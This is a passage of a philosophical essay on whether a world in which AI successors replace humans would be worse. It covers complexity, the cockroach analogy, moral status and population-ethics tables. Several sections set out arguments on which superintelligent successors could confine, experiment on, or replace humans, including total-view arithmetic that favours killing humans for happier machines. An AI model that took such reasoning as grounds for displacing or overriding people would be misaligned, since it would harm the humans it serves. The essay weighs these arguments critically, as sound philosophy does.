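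In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines complexity without any value. A future society has advanced technology and many structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but it contains nobody who is conscious or whose welfare matters. Bostrom compares it to "a Disneyland with no children". Competition might produce such a society if conscious minds were less efficient than unconscious ones.

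This society would probably have more depth and effective complexity than present-day humanity. Anyone who thinks complexity is the only thing that makes a world better must therefore prefer this society to a world of humans. Very few people would have that preference, so complexity is at most one good among others. It is harder to say whether the society would be better than bare rock.

Someone who accepts Nozick's proposal that organic unity gives things value can say that a civilisation without consciousness would be valuable. His definition doesn't mention experience, and a civilisation whose factories, libraries and machines worked together would have a great deal of organic unity. On this view, consciousness makes a world better partly because a mind unites so many different things, but other things can do that too.

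In a 1973 paper on environmental ethics, the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth destroying every living thing he could before he died. Many people think this would be wrong, even though no person would be left to miss what he destroyed. If it also seems wrong for the last conscious being in the universe to blow up the unconscious civilisation on a whim, perhaps that civilisation is worth something.

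But we may be judging the last being's character. People dislike pointless destruction, and would probably also disapprove of someone who spent his final hour smashing unusual rocks. An accident is a better test because there is nobody to blame. If a stray black hole swallowed the civilisation with no one there to see it, some people would still feel that something good had been lost, and others would feel nothing once they stopped imagining themselves watching.

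Those who do feel a loss should also say how large it is. Suppose the civilisation would run for a billion years, but starting it would give one person an hour of toothache. Someone who refuses to start it thinks a billion years of unobserved complexity is worth less than avoiding an hour of toothache. Someone who would start it might still refuse if it meant a day of torture. Both can believe that complexity has intrinsic value and still give it very little weight.

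A brain that has permanently lost consciousness may keep most of its structure for a while, and a perfect digital record of the brain would preserve nearly all of that structure. Complexity hardly changes in these cases, but most people think almost everything of value is gone.

Moore's later view of beauty suggests a compromise in which complexity matters as part of experience. It might have almost no value on its own but make a conscious life better, for instance when someone follows a fugue instead of hearing a single note.

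*The Complex Brain Hypothesis* (2026) explores a possible link between complexity and the richness of experience. It applies the example of cream and coffee to the brain, where very disordered activity could have high entropy but low apparent complexity. If experience becomes richer as complexity increases, it would be richest somewhere between rigid order and randomness. Complexity would then be useful evidence of a rich inner life, but it would not measure how well that life was going, because a rich experience can be a terrible one.

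### If nearly everything is equally complex

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram treats every natural process as a computation and proposes that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated. He calls this the principle of computational equivalence. If it is true, a brain is no more sophisticated than a thunderstorm, and complexity does not set humans apart.

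His evidence comes largely from very simple programs. Rule 30, for example, works on a row of black and white cells. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour. Starting from a single black cell, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the rows begin

1
111
11001
1101111

After a few hundred rows, much of the pattern looks random, but its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny because the rule and the number of rows are enough to reproduce it.

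Matthew Cook, while working for Wolfram, proved that another of these programs, Rule 110, is universal, meaning that it can carry out any calculation a computer can, given the right starting row and enough time. Wolfram thinks that this ability is common in nature and that nothing can go beyond it. If he is right, storms, brains and planet-sized computers are all equally sophisticated in the calculations they can do.

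The principle is a conjecture, and the words "almost all" and "obviously simple" leave it vague. Carroll also doubts that complexity in our universe arose as it does in Wolfram's programs, where it comes entirely from the rules. In standard physics, he says, much of it was already implicit in slight unevenness in the early universe. Even if he is right about its origin, brains and storms could still be equally sophisticated in Wolfram's sense.

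A more direct objection is that what a system could compute is different from what it does compute. A laptop showing a screensaver could be checking a proof, but it isn't. A storm might be able to imitate a brain if someone could arrange every air molecule correctly at the start, but ordinary storms don't form memories or make plans. Humans can therefore differ enormously from storms even if Wolfram is right.

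Those differences are in what humans think, feel and do, and a defender who appeals to them is no longer appealing to complexity. But if the principle is right and nothing can be more sophisticated than a brain, a successor can't claim that greater sophistication makes it worth more than humans. It would have to point to something else, such as how much it knows or how well its life goes.

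## The cockroach analogy

The AI researcher Hintze (2017) imagines having to persuade a superintelligence to keep him alive. He would appeal to its compassion, mention that he might have helped create it, and argue that "diversity has a value all in itself". He admits he finds it hard to make a compelling case for humanity as a whole.

The cockroach analogy is a reply to his appeal to diversity. Someone about to spray a kitchen for cockroaches would not stop if told that cockroaches make the world more diverse, and a successor might be equally unmoved if told the same about humans.

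The argument has no standard source. Cockroach comparisons in discussions of AI are usually about intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said in Quartz's *Q&A* that it would be scary if "we are to computers as cockroaches or fleas are to us". In a 2023 interview, excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he feared that AI would become as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to cockroaches. Neither remark is about what cockroaches or humans add to the world.

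Applied to diversity, the argument runs:

1. Cockroaches add to the world's diversity.
2. Humans give this little weight when it conflicts with their own purposes.
3. Successors would stand to humans as humans stand to cockroaches.
4. Therefore, successors would give the diversity that humans add little weight when it conflicts with their own purposes.

The first premise is true on any plausible measure, and on some measures cockroaches add more diversity than humans do. The other two premises are less certain.

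### What successors would do and what they should do

The conclusion is a prediction that successors would give human diversity little weight. A moral version of the argument, concluding that they would be right to do so, needs stronger premises. It requires that humans are right to treat cockroaches as they do, and that successors would surpass humans in whatever quality makes that treatment acceptable.

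Either version could be sound without the other. Someone could have correctly predicted that slave owners would give little weight to the interests of the people they enslaved, but the slave owners were still wrong to do so. Successors might also look after humans even if they were entitled to ignore them, as some people carry spiders outdoors even though they think it would be fine to kill them.

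The forecast rests on a single example of how a powerful species treats weaker ones, and that example is mixed. Humans are the only species that passes laws to protect others, but they have also driven many species extinct. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) suggests that some superintelligent beings could behave far better than humans and others far worse, but expects them to see a reason to protect other species. They would understand the value of diversity more fully and would protect older species in case some quality disappeared with them, which Van Belle calls the insurance principle. This would matter most if machines could not reproduce what human experience is like. Van Belle has high confidence in the principle but acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports it.

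*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) treats the analogy's forecast as a warning but does not accept its moral version. It models the risks from superintelligence on the ways people domesticate, experiment on, befriend and eat animals, and proposes a "Shepherd Test" for AIs. To pass, an AI would have to recognise that it could domesticate humans, for instance by manipulating what they want, and refrain because it would be wrong.

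Both versions also depend on what "stand to" means in the third premise. Foresight Institute's *The Black Box Fallacy* criticises people for drawing a line with cockroaches at one end, humans in the middle and superintelligence at the far end. It compares this line to the medieval Great Chain of Being and argues that it explains very little. It also argues that minds are unlikely to go far beyond the human level, because evolution has usually favoured many small brains over one big one. That is weak evidence about machines, because animals had to fuel their brains with whatever food they could find, and a data centre does not have that limit.

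The complaint is stronger against the moral version, because a successor could be much more intelligent than humans without mattering more. For example, a brilliant surgeon has no stronger claim to a donated kidney than someone who failed every exam.

### What people do to cockroaches

Spraying a kitchen for cockroaches shows very little about how much people value diversity. Nautilus' *Consider the Cockroach* puts the number of cockroach species between 3,500 and 9,000, with only a handful of them pests. According to The Georgia Review's *The Slow and Tender Death of Cockroaches*, about thirty species live alongside humans, which is less than 1% of even the lowest estimate. The species that people spray are in no danger of dying out, so killing a few hundred German cockroaches leaves the world as diverse as before. Someone who valued diversity very highly could do it without acting against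 that value.

The second premise requires cases in which a whole species is at risk. Most cockroach species live in tropical or subtropical forests, where people threaten them by clearing land without thinking about cockroaches. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this sort of relationship indifference and observes that it has left many rainforest plants and animals considerably worse off.

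People go to great trouble to save some species but not others. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the effort to protect pandas with the little-noticed extinctions of the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog. If people valued species only for adding diversity, they would not favor pandas over earwigs in this way.

So the second premise is roughly right, although people give diversity more weight when they like a species for some other reason. By analogy, humans would do well if their successors happened to find them appealing, but their contribution to diversity wouldn't help them much by itself.

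Taken literally, the comparison is more encouraging about survival. In *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list about the far future, Finney (1998) noted that roaches, lice and fleas have thrived alongside humans. But they thrived largely because people could not get rid of them, and a superintelligence might be far better at eliminating pests.

### The kind and the individual

Even successors who cared a great deal about diversity might do nothing for most people. A species can survive the deaths of nearly all its members, so these successors could preserve humanity's contribution to diversity by keeping a small captive population.

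It might need very few people. Geneticists often measure a population's diversity by the chance that two copies of a gene, picked at random, are different. If a successor kept n unrelated people chosen at random, then on average

share of genetic diversity kept = 1 − 1/(2n)

Each person carries two copies of most genes, so n people carry 2n copies, and the chance of picking the same copy twice is 1/(2n). That is also the fraction of genetic diversity lost, so 50 people would keep 99% of it and 500 would keep 99.9%. Either group would lack many rare gene variants and, because it is small, would lose more diversity in every generation. But a successor could reduce both losses by choosing people who differ genetically and freezing sperm and eggs from the rest.

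A defender could object that much of human diversity is cultural. Preserving cultures would require a larger reserve, but it would still leave out most people. A reserve with 500 speakers of each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages would hold 3.5 million people, or about one in 2,300 of those alive today.

Whether a successor could do without living humans depends on how diversity is counted over time. If a kind of creature counts only while some of its members are alive, frozen embryos are no substitute for living people. If it counts as long as someone could bring it back, the embryos might be enough. *Epistle to the successor*, an essay addressed to a future AI, replies that keeping humanity might be cheaper than eliminating it and resurrecting it later, but this is an argument about expense rather than diversity. If a world's diversity includes everything that has ever lived in it,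 humans would still count after their extinction, as dodos do now, and the world would lose only the new variety humans would have gone on to create.

A captive population might also live badly. The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy describes a future in which people are safe and alive but decide nothing, "like animals in a zoo" (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). Successors might also change the people they kept. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether people with unlimited technology would preserve botflies, whose larvae eat their way out of living animals, exactly as they are. Most people would probably want at least to give the victims an anaesthetic. A successor that found some human states of mind equally abhorrent might remove loneliness or music from human life.

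Diversity could even be a reason to alter humans. People have turned one species into hundreds of breeds of dog, and a successor that wanted variety could do the same with us. There would be more kinds of human, though perhaps none of them would be what people today hope humanity will become.

This is a more serious problem for Hintze than the possibility that successors would not care about diversity. He was pleading for his own life, but diversity gives a successor a reason to keep someone like him, not him in particular, and only until it has enough such people.

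### Chimpanzees, cows, ants and bees

Other writers have compared humans with animals that people treat quite differently from cockroaches. Each comparison makes its own assumption about successors.

| Animal | What humans do with it | What the comparison assumes about successors |
|---|---|---|
| Cockroach | Kill some species on sight and ignore the rest | They find humans a nuisance or don't notice them |
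| Chimpanzee | Decide its future, and protect it in some places | They are beyond human control |
| Cow | Keep it in large numbers for milk and meat | They want something that humans are the cheapest way to get |
| Ant | Study it, and crush it by accident | They have options that humans cannot conceive of |
| Bee | Protect it because it pollinates crops | They benefit from humans in a way that is hard to replace |

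Musk's remark about chimpanzees was only about control. It implies nothing about whether successors would be kind, because people have kept chimpanzees both in sanctuaries and in laboratories.

Yudkowsky and Soares use farm animals to show how little protection usefulness provides. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, they note that nobody has a better way to make eggs than to have chickens lay them, so factory farms keep chickens in whatever conditions produce eggs most cheaply. Breeders have also given some modern chickens breasts so large that the birds can't walk. Cows may lose even this protection, since several companies are trying to make beef without them. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, describes how a few horses remained useful after machines replaced them, while others survived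 because their owners loved them.

The comparison with bees is more hopeful. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* imagines a "Bee Intelligentsia" that worries, in 10,000 BC, about the growing abilities of humans. The bees are right that humans might wipe them out, but they overestimate the risk, because humans need pollination and so have a reason to help them flourish. People have no such reason to help jellyfish or plankton, the post adds, but they avoid jellyfish because swimming away is easier than exterminating them, and they ignore plankton. It argues that such peaceful arrangements far outnumber catastrophes, and that greater power would not change the odds, since it would make it easier for an AI to avoid or cooperate with humans as well as to destroy them.

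That last step is doubtful. Greater power also makes it easier to replace whatever humans provide, which removes the reason to cooperate with them. People would have less reason to protect bees if a cheap machine could pollinate an orchard. Counting the species that humans have left in peace is also misleading, because it omits the ones they wiped out.

In *Ants and the superintelligence* (2016), the investor Brad Feld says he is curious about ants and studies them. He also benefits from their existence "until they accidentally, or deliberately, do something to modify my world." If our successors felt the same about humans, they could find us interesting and still get rid of us when we got in their way.

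*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, reverses the ant comparison by making the ants the masters. It presents a series of imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, the humans find killing anteaters so satisfying that they breed them on huge farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants could not understand what an anteater farm is, even if somebody explained it. In another, humans fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting ants, but leave the ants on Earth because they regard the Ant Hill as sacred.

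Conitzer asks what it would take for a superintelligence to follow human wishes, not whether it would want humans around. But his memoirs suggest that successors who were sincerely devoted to us could still preserve the wrong thing, which is a further problem for anyone who hopes they will preserve humanity.

Diversity explains little in any of these cases. People protect bees because they need them and keep cows because they like beef. How successors would treat humans seems to depend mostly on what the successors want, and comparisons with animals can't establish that.

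### Whether reason is a threshold

An obvious reply to the third premise is that humans have plans and reasons, and cockroaches do not. A woman training to be a nurse has thought about and chosen her future, and she can object if someone takes it from her. A successor could plan further ahead and reason better than humans, but that might be only a difference of degree, while cockroaches do not reason about their lives at all.

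This reply applies to the moral version of the argument. A being's moral status is how much it counts in its own right, compared with others. If moral status requires only a certain amount of reason, every being with at least that amount has the same status, even if some have far more. But if status keeps rising with reason, a successor could be as far above humans as humans are above cockroaches.

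The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks reason is a threshold for personhood. He holds that anyone who can reason about what to do and take part in holding others to account is a person, and that all persons have equal status. Human equality seems to support him, because a brilliant logician has no stronger right to life than someone who reasons badly.

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that human equality is compatible with a weaker sort of threshold. A language school might put students with quite different abilities in the same intermediate class and still have an advanced class. Likewise, all human persons might have the same moral status because the differences between them are fairly small, while a being that reasoned far better than any human might have a higher status. Agar calls such beings post-persons.

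Agar thinks post-persons are possible because there are already three levels of status: a rock has none, a sheep has some, and a person has more. The range of possible minds above the human level is vast, so it would be surprising if it contained no further level. Nobody can describe what would put a being at that level, but Agar expects this, because anyone who fully understood a kind of reasoning special to post-persons could do it, at least clumsily, and would be a post-person too. He would therefore defer to sincere beings with superior minds, much as he accepts from better mathematicians that 0.999... equals 1 although it still seems absurd to him.

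Three levels are weak evidence for a fourth. Each step up also adds a new kind of capacity, first feeling and then reason, but a mind that reasoned much better than ours would have more of a capacity we already have. A fourth level would need a capacity as different from reason as reason is from feeling. Such a capacity may exist, but Agar's pattern does not show that better reasoning would lead to it.

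Deferring is also riskier here than in mathematics. People can check a proof that 0.999... equals 1, and nobody loses anything if it is true. A claim to higher status would benefit the beings who made it, and the people it demoted could not check it. Agar assumes the superior beings are sincere, but slave owners were often sincere too.

Finney suggests a different reason to think humans have passed a threshold that insects haven't, which is that insects may have no understanding at all. Their failure to understand humans would then be poor evidence that humans would fail to understand their own successors. Even a butterfly's simple picture of the world lets it avoid large animals, and humans might predict their successors at least that well. Conitzer is less confident. He accepts that language and culture could take human understanding a long way, but doubts there is any guarantee that nothing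 lies beyond it. A century after physicists developed quantum theory, people still have little intuitive grasp of it.

### If status comes in degrees

If Agar is right that successors have a higher moral status, how badly this affects humans depends on what higher status gives a being. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) distinguishes two possibilities. In the first, every being with moral status gets the same protections, but the protections of higher-status beings count for more. In the second, higher-status beings get additional kinds of protection. For example, many people think it is wrong to be cruel to a dog or a human patient, but that only the patient has to consent to surgery.

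If higher status gives interests more weight, the gap could be disastrous for humans. If a successor's interests counted 1,000 times as much as ours, a fairly small benefit to it could outweigh a person's life. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) raises the worry that beings of superhuman status could have a legitimate claim to most scarce resources, even at humanity's expense. But if higher status instead brings extra kinds of protection, successors could have rights that humans lack without humans losing any of their own. The philosopher David Wendler rejects both views because he thinks no property raises a being's moral status.

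The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggests that moral status affects when it is permissible to sacrifice someone. Most people think it could be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to stop a disaster that would destroy a town. So persons do not have absolute protection, and post-persons might have stronger protection. For instance, even if saving a certain number of humans would justify killing one human, it might not justify killing one post-person.

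Agar expects the difference in status to matter well beyond emergencies. People think it is acceptable to feed carrots to rabbits, and to do painful experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, because of differences in status. By the same reasoning, post-persons might be entitled to experiment on humans to cure their own diseases. Agar concludes that creating post-persons would be wrong because their needs would come before ours.

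Agar considers two explanations of why it is wrong for people to sacrifice one another for such benefits. One is that persons can reason about what to do, and the other is that persons have the highest status of anyone involved. If the second is right, humans would lose their protection when post-persons arrived, without having changed. Agar prefers the second explanation because it fits how people treat monkeys and carrots.

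The first explanation seems better to me. A surgeon who refuses to take a healthy man's kidney against his will is thinking about the man, and would not change her mind if she learned that the kidney was for someone of higher status. The first explanation also fits the treatment of monkeys, if monkeys cannot reason in the required way. *Artificial Persons* (2026) takes a similar view, in which a person is a being that can be reasonable and rational and can cooperate with others on fair terms. On this view, these abilities call for a kind of respect that the mere ability to feel does not. Humans would still have them if a far greater mind appeared.

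But reason cannot be the whole explanation. A newborn baby has no plans and cannot hold anyone to account, yet people give it at least as much protection as an adult. They may do so because of what the baby will become, what it can feel, or the fact that it is human. The last of these would be partiality towards one's own species, which raises separate problems.

### Agreements

Unlike cockroaches, humans can also make promises and trade. Katja Grace argues in *We Don't Trade With Ants* that people don't trade with ants largely because they can't communicate with them. Ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning places people can't reach, but nobody can explain to them what they would get in return. A superintelligence could easily explain such a trade to humans.

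The ability to make an agreement looks like a threshold. A child who understands "you can have the bicycle back on Tuesday" can make a deal with a professor. But having something to offer is a matter of degree, and humans could have very little to offer a greater mind.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even an indifferent superintelligence might have a reason to treat humans well, because humans can refuse to produce things for it. Suppose a town smelts 10 tonnes of zinc a year. A superintelligence could seize this year's zinc, but the townspeople would then stop working. If it instead paid them with goods it valued at 6 tonnes of zinc, it would gain 4 tonnes a year. After three years it would have gained 12 tonnes, compared with 10 from seizing the zinc.

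If a machine could produce 20 tonnes from the same ore and power, the townspeople could still keep an agreement, but they would have nothing the superintelligence wanted. In *But why would the AI kill us*, written partly in response to Grace, Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange humans into a better trading partner. So humans do differ from cockroaches, but the difference reliably protects them only while they are productive or strong enough to cause trouble.

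An agreement made during that period might last longer if successors kept their word after the agreement stopped benefiting them, which would depend on their character.

### Being moral, and being the makers

Humans are moral agents, meaning they can recognise that an action is wrong and decide against it. A cockroach can't, so it does nothing wrong when it eats someone's bread. Moral agency also seems to be a threshold, because a person with ordinary moral sense is responsible for a theft even if a saint would have felt worse about it. A successor could have a much finer sense of right and wrong and still owe humans an explanation of how it treats them, just as a judge owes one to a petty thief.

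But moral agency also means humans can be blamed. Van Belle thinks that sentient superintelligences would judge humanity partly on its moral behaviour and would probably be discerning enough to judge individuals separately. A successor that looked at wars and factory farms might conclude that humans were more dangerous than any insect and had less excuse. Moral agency then supports treating humans as people who can answer for their conduct, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be judged favourably.

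The last difference is that humans would have made their successors, whereas cockroaches did not make us. This is a historical fact rather than an ability, so a greater mind could not make it insignificant by comparison. People can owe gratitude to parents much less clever than they are, and they do not owe less as they learn more.

It is less clear whether successors would owe humans a debt. Van Belle has low confidence that artificial beings would feel bound to their makers, because parents and children may care for each other for reasons specific to biology and human society. Successors might also resent their origins if people had made them mainly to do unpaid work. Any gratitude might extend only to the engineers, although a successor that had learned from the writings of millions of people would have reason to thank them too.

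Kinship can also be dangerous. Agar points out that medical researchers use monkeys because they are closely related to us. If post-persons had developed from humans and suffered from similar diseases, humans might be ideal subjects for their experiments.

### If people are wrong about cockroaches

All of these replies accept that people are right to give cockroaches little weight. Someone could instead accept the comparison and conclude that people should treat cockroaches better. If diversity gives successors a reason to protect humans, it also gives humans a reason to protect cockroaches, and that reason can be good even though people ignore it.

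Cockroaches are easier to value than their reputation suggests. Assuming they are all like the ones in kitchens is like assuming all birds are like chickens. Nautilus describes species in jewel-like blues and greens, species whose pairs stay together for years, and species that feed their young a kind of milk.

Some authors think treating other species better would also be prudent. Van Belle proposes a principle called "recurprocity", under which a being can hope its superiors will treat it roughly as it treats its inferiors. A superintelligence might then treat humans well in the hope that its own successor would treat it well. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) goes further and holds that how humanity lives with nature will help determine how a superintelligence treats humanity.

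The reply is speculative as a forecast. The hope gives a superintelligence a reason to be kind only if it expects to have a successor that will care how it behaved. An AI trained on human writing might learn from how people treat animals, but it would also read many books that condemn such treatment, and its makers could train it to agree with those books. The reply's moral claim doesn't depend on any of these assumptions, because it requires only consistency.

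However, consistency would not demand much. Protecting the diversity of cockroaches mostly means leaving their forests standing, and someone who campaigns for those forests can still kill the cockroaches in their own kitchen. Successors who took the same view would set aside a place for humans and might feel free to kill any they found outside it.

Objecting to the spraying as well means caring about individual cockroaches, which makes sense only if they can feel something. Nobody knows whether they can. Van Belle suggests that higher beings should give creatures the benefit of the doubt, and cites a 2022 British law that extends protection to lobsters and octopuses. Anyone who gave cockroaches the benefit of the doubt would have a reason to think that successors should take account of each human. But that reason would be humans' ability to feel, so it would apply even if humans added nothing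 to the world's diversity.

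## What theories that count only welfare say about a world without humans

If humans matter because they can feel, one way to judge a world is by how well life goes for everyone in it. Comparing worlds with and without humans this way is hard, because a world without humans might contain fewer beings, more beings, or different ones. A population axiology is a theory that ranks worlds as better or worse when they differ in the number and kinds of beings they contain.

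### Rules for ranking worlds

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Population axiology*, surveys the main theories. They give each being a number for the welfare of its whole life, with zero for a life on the border of being worth living. They also count everyone who ever lives, including the dead and those not yet born. If a world contains n beings whose average welfare is a, then

total view: value = n × a

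average view: value = a

critical-level view: value = n × (a − c)

On the total view, a world is better when the sum of welfare in it is greater. On the average view, only welfare per being matters. On a critical-level view, an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above a critical level, which defenders usually set somewhat above zero.

Person-affecting views start from a different thought, which the philosopher Jan Narveson expressed by saying that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". They have no single formula. One version, necessitarianism, counts only those who will exist whatever we choose:

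value = total welfare of the beings who exist in every available world

None of these rules gives weight to interest or diversity as such. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2024), the philosophers Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas study theories on which a world's value depends only on how many beings it contains at each level of welfare. On these theories, if a copy of an existing machine replaces the last human and has the same welfare, the world's value doesn't change. On person-affecting views, it also matters which individuals exist, but not how much they differ from one another.

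Interest and diversity can still count indirectly. If a million machines each gained 0.001 units of welfare from watching humans, humans would add 1,000 units to the total on top of their own welfare.

A person can use one of these rules without thinking that only welfare matters. Greaves explains that most work in the field assumes that the worlds it compares are equal in all other values. Someone who thinks variety among lives is good in itself has to add that value to the formulas.

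### Four units of resources

Suppose there are four units of some resource, each able to support one life, and that a machine's life has a welfare of 2 and a human's 1. The table shows how several worlds score, with a critical level of 1.2.

| World | Total view | Average view | Critical-level view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four machines | 8 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Two machines and two humans | 6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
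| Four machines and two extra humans | 10 | 1.67 | 2.8 |
| Four humans | 4 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Nobody | 0 | No score | 0 |

If humans and machines have to share the four units, the world with only machines does best on all three views, because each human takes up a unit that could have supported a happier life.

In the third row, two humans live alongside the four machines without taking anything from them, perhaps by using farmland the machines don't need. On the total view, the world is now better with humans, because the total rises from 8 to 10. So on this view, whether humans make the world better depends on whether they displace others.

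On the other two views, the world is worse with the humans even though they displace nobody and have lives worth living. The average falls from 2 to 1.67 because the humans are less happy than the machines. The critical-level score falls from 3.2 to 2.8 because each human is 0.2 below the critical level. With a critical level of 0.8 instead, the humans would raise the score from 4.8 to 5.2, so a defender of the critical-level view has to say where the level is and why.

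The last two rows compare humans with an empty world. Four humans are better than nobody on the total view but worse than nobody on the critical-level view, even though all four are glad to be alive. The average view can't rank an empty world, since it has no welfare to average. On each of these views, a galaxy of unconscious machines would count as empty, however intricate it was.

### What is wrong with each rule

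Each rule has consequences that most people find hard to accept. On the total view, 801 beings with a welfare of 0.01 each are better than the four machines, because the beings' total is 8.01. More generally, the total view implies that for any world of excellent lives, there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. If successors could run vast numbers of such minds using few resources, the total view might favour replacing happy humans with them.

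The average and critical-level views lead to what Greaves calls the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose we have to add to the four machines either twelve humans, each with a welfare of 1, or one miserable being with a welfare of −1. The humans would lower the average to 1.25 and the critical-level score to 0.8. The miserable being would lower them only to 1.4 and 1.0. Both views therefore imply that adding the miserable being is better than adding twelve people with good lives.

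One response replaces the critical level with a range, so that adding a life within the range makes the world neither better, worse, nor exactly as good. With a range from 0.5 to 1.5, adding the two humans would have this result. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* objects that on such views, lives with nothing good or bad in them could cancel out the goodness or badness of other lives.

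A better rule may not exist. Several philosophers have proved that no population axiology can satisfy all the conditions in certain sets, though each condition seems compelling on its own. Greaves concludes that choosing an axiology seems to mean choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up.

### Killing humans and not creating them

Person-affecting views distinguish sharply between killing humans and never creating them. Suppose two machines will exist whatever we do, and we can create either two more machines or two humans. Under the necessitarian rule, only those who will exist whichever option we choose count. Neither option is better, because only the first two machines meet that condition.

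If the two humans are already alive, killing them halfway through their lives would leave each with a welfare of 0.5 and free up enough resources for one new machine.

| Rule | Let the humans live | Kill them and create a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 6 | 7 |
| Average view | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Critical-level view (c = 1.2) | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Necessitarian view | 6 | 5 |

Only the total view favours killing the humans here. The necessitarian view opposes it because the humans lose 1 unit of welfare in total and the new machine's happiness doesn't count. The average view opposes it because the dead humans still count, and their lives are worse than they would otherwise have been. But if each machine had a welfare of 4, the average would rise from 2.5 to 2.6 and the critical-level score from 5.2 to 7, so both of those views would favour the killing. The necessitarian view would still oppose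 it.

Someone can accept the total view as a ranking of outcomes and still believe that humans have a right not to be killed.

When everyone alive is in danger, the theories may agree about what to do. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics* (2014) compares saving 100 million people from malaria with removing a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone. About seven billion people were alive at the time, so removing that risk would save 700 million of them on average. Someone who cares only about existing people therefore has good reason to remove the risk, even without counting future generations.

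The theories differ most when nobody dies early. If people gradually stopped having children and left the Earth to machines, little would be wrong with this on a person-affecting view beyond any hardship for the last generation. On the total view, whether it was a loss would depend on how much welfare resulted from the machines' use of the Earth.

The idea that adding happy people is neutral is hard to turn into a consistent theory. The philosopher John Broome points out that some ways of adding someone are better than others. Suppose we could add the same two humans with a welfare of either 1 or 2. If each option were exactly as good as adding nobody, they would be equally good, but the higher welfare is clearly better.

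Necessitarianism avoids this when we can only choose between the two levels of welfare, because the humans then exist either way. But if we could also choose not to create them, their welfare would stop counting and the two levels would rank equally. It is odd that adding an option nobody takes changes how the other two rank.

*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) offers another way to favour particular beings. An agent weights each being's welfare by how closely that being is connected to the agent's own identity, then adds up the results. Suppose each machine has a welfare of 2 and each human a welfare of 1, and a human gives other humans a weight of 1 and machines a weight of 0.4. The human would score a world of four machines at 3.2 and a world of two humans and two machines at 3.6. A machine with the opposite weights would score them at 8 and 4.8. This could explain why humans and machines would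 each prefer a world with more of their own kind, but it doesn't give a ranking that both must accept.

### Minds that gain more from resources

The machines in the example get only twice as much welfare from a unit as humans do. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) think the real difference could be far greater. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they describe nine ways digital minds could be super-beneficiaries.

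Computers can copy a digital mind quickly, and it doesn't need a house or a car. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people, and so have thousands of years of experience in a single year.

Other ways depend on what the minds are like. Boredom and tolerance limit human pleasure. Evolution may also have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because an animal can lose far more in a few seconds in a fire than it can gain from a meal. Designers could make minds without these limits. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, they could also make minds with desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as the desire that at least fourteen stars exist.

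*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the 2020 paper seems to conflate two possibilities, that one digital mind could outweigh a human and that a large number could do so collectively. Only the total view treats these alike. Suppose the same resources could support either 100 digital minds with a welfare of 0.5 each or one human with a welfare of 1. The digital minds have a higher total, 50 against 1, but their average is half the human's, and with a critical level of 1.2 they score −70 against the human's −0.2. So a large number of modestly happy minds is a reason to replace humans only on views, such as the total view, that count adding such minds as an improvement.

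Super-beneficiaries might not exist soon. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked experts how much digital welfare would come, ten years after the first digital mind, from minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The reasons for doubt included that such minds would require further breakthroughs and that companies would have little commercial incentive to build them. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adds that digital minds might have strong desires but few conscious experiences, and that philosophers disagree about whether desires alone would give them much of a claim to welfare.

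Shulman and Bostrom think that if super-beneficiaries existed, the simplest utilitarian conclusion would be to give them everything and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. Person-affecting views may give us no reason to create super-beneficiaries, but once these beings exist, their welfare counts too, so these views would then offer humans less protection.

Rules that seem fair could also harm humans. If humans and digital minds all received the same basic income and digital minds multiplied quickly, each share might fall below what a human needs to survive.

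### A very small share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. They estimate that this would be about 99.99% as good as possible on the total view and might be more than 90% as good as possible from an ordinary human perspective.

The estimate for the total view is correct if welfare rises in proportion to resources. Suppose there are 10,000 units of resources, each of which produces k units of welfare if given to super-beneficiaries and 1 if given to humans. Giving humans one unit of resources changes total welfare from 10,000k to 9,999k + 1. If k is 2, as in the earlier example, the new total is 99.995% of the maximum. As k grows, this share falls toward 99.99% but never below it.

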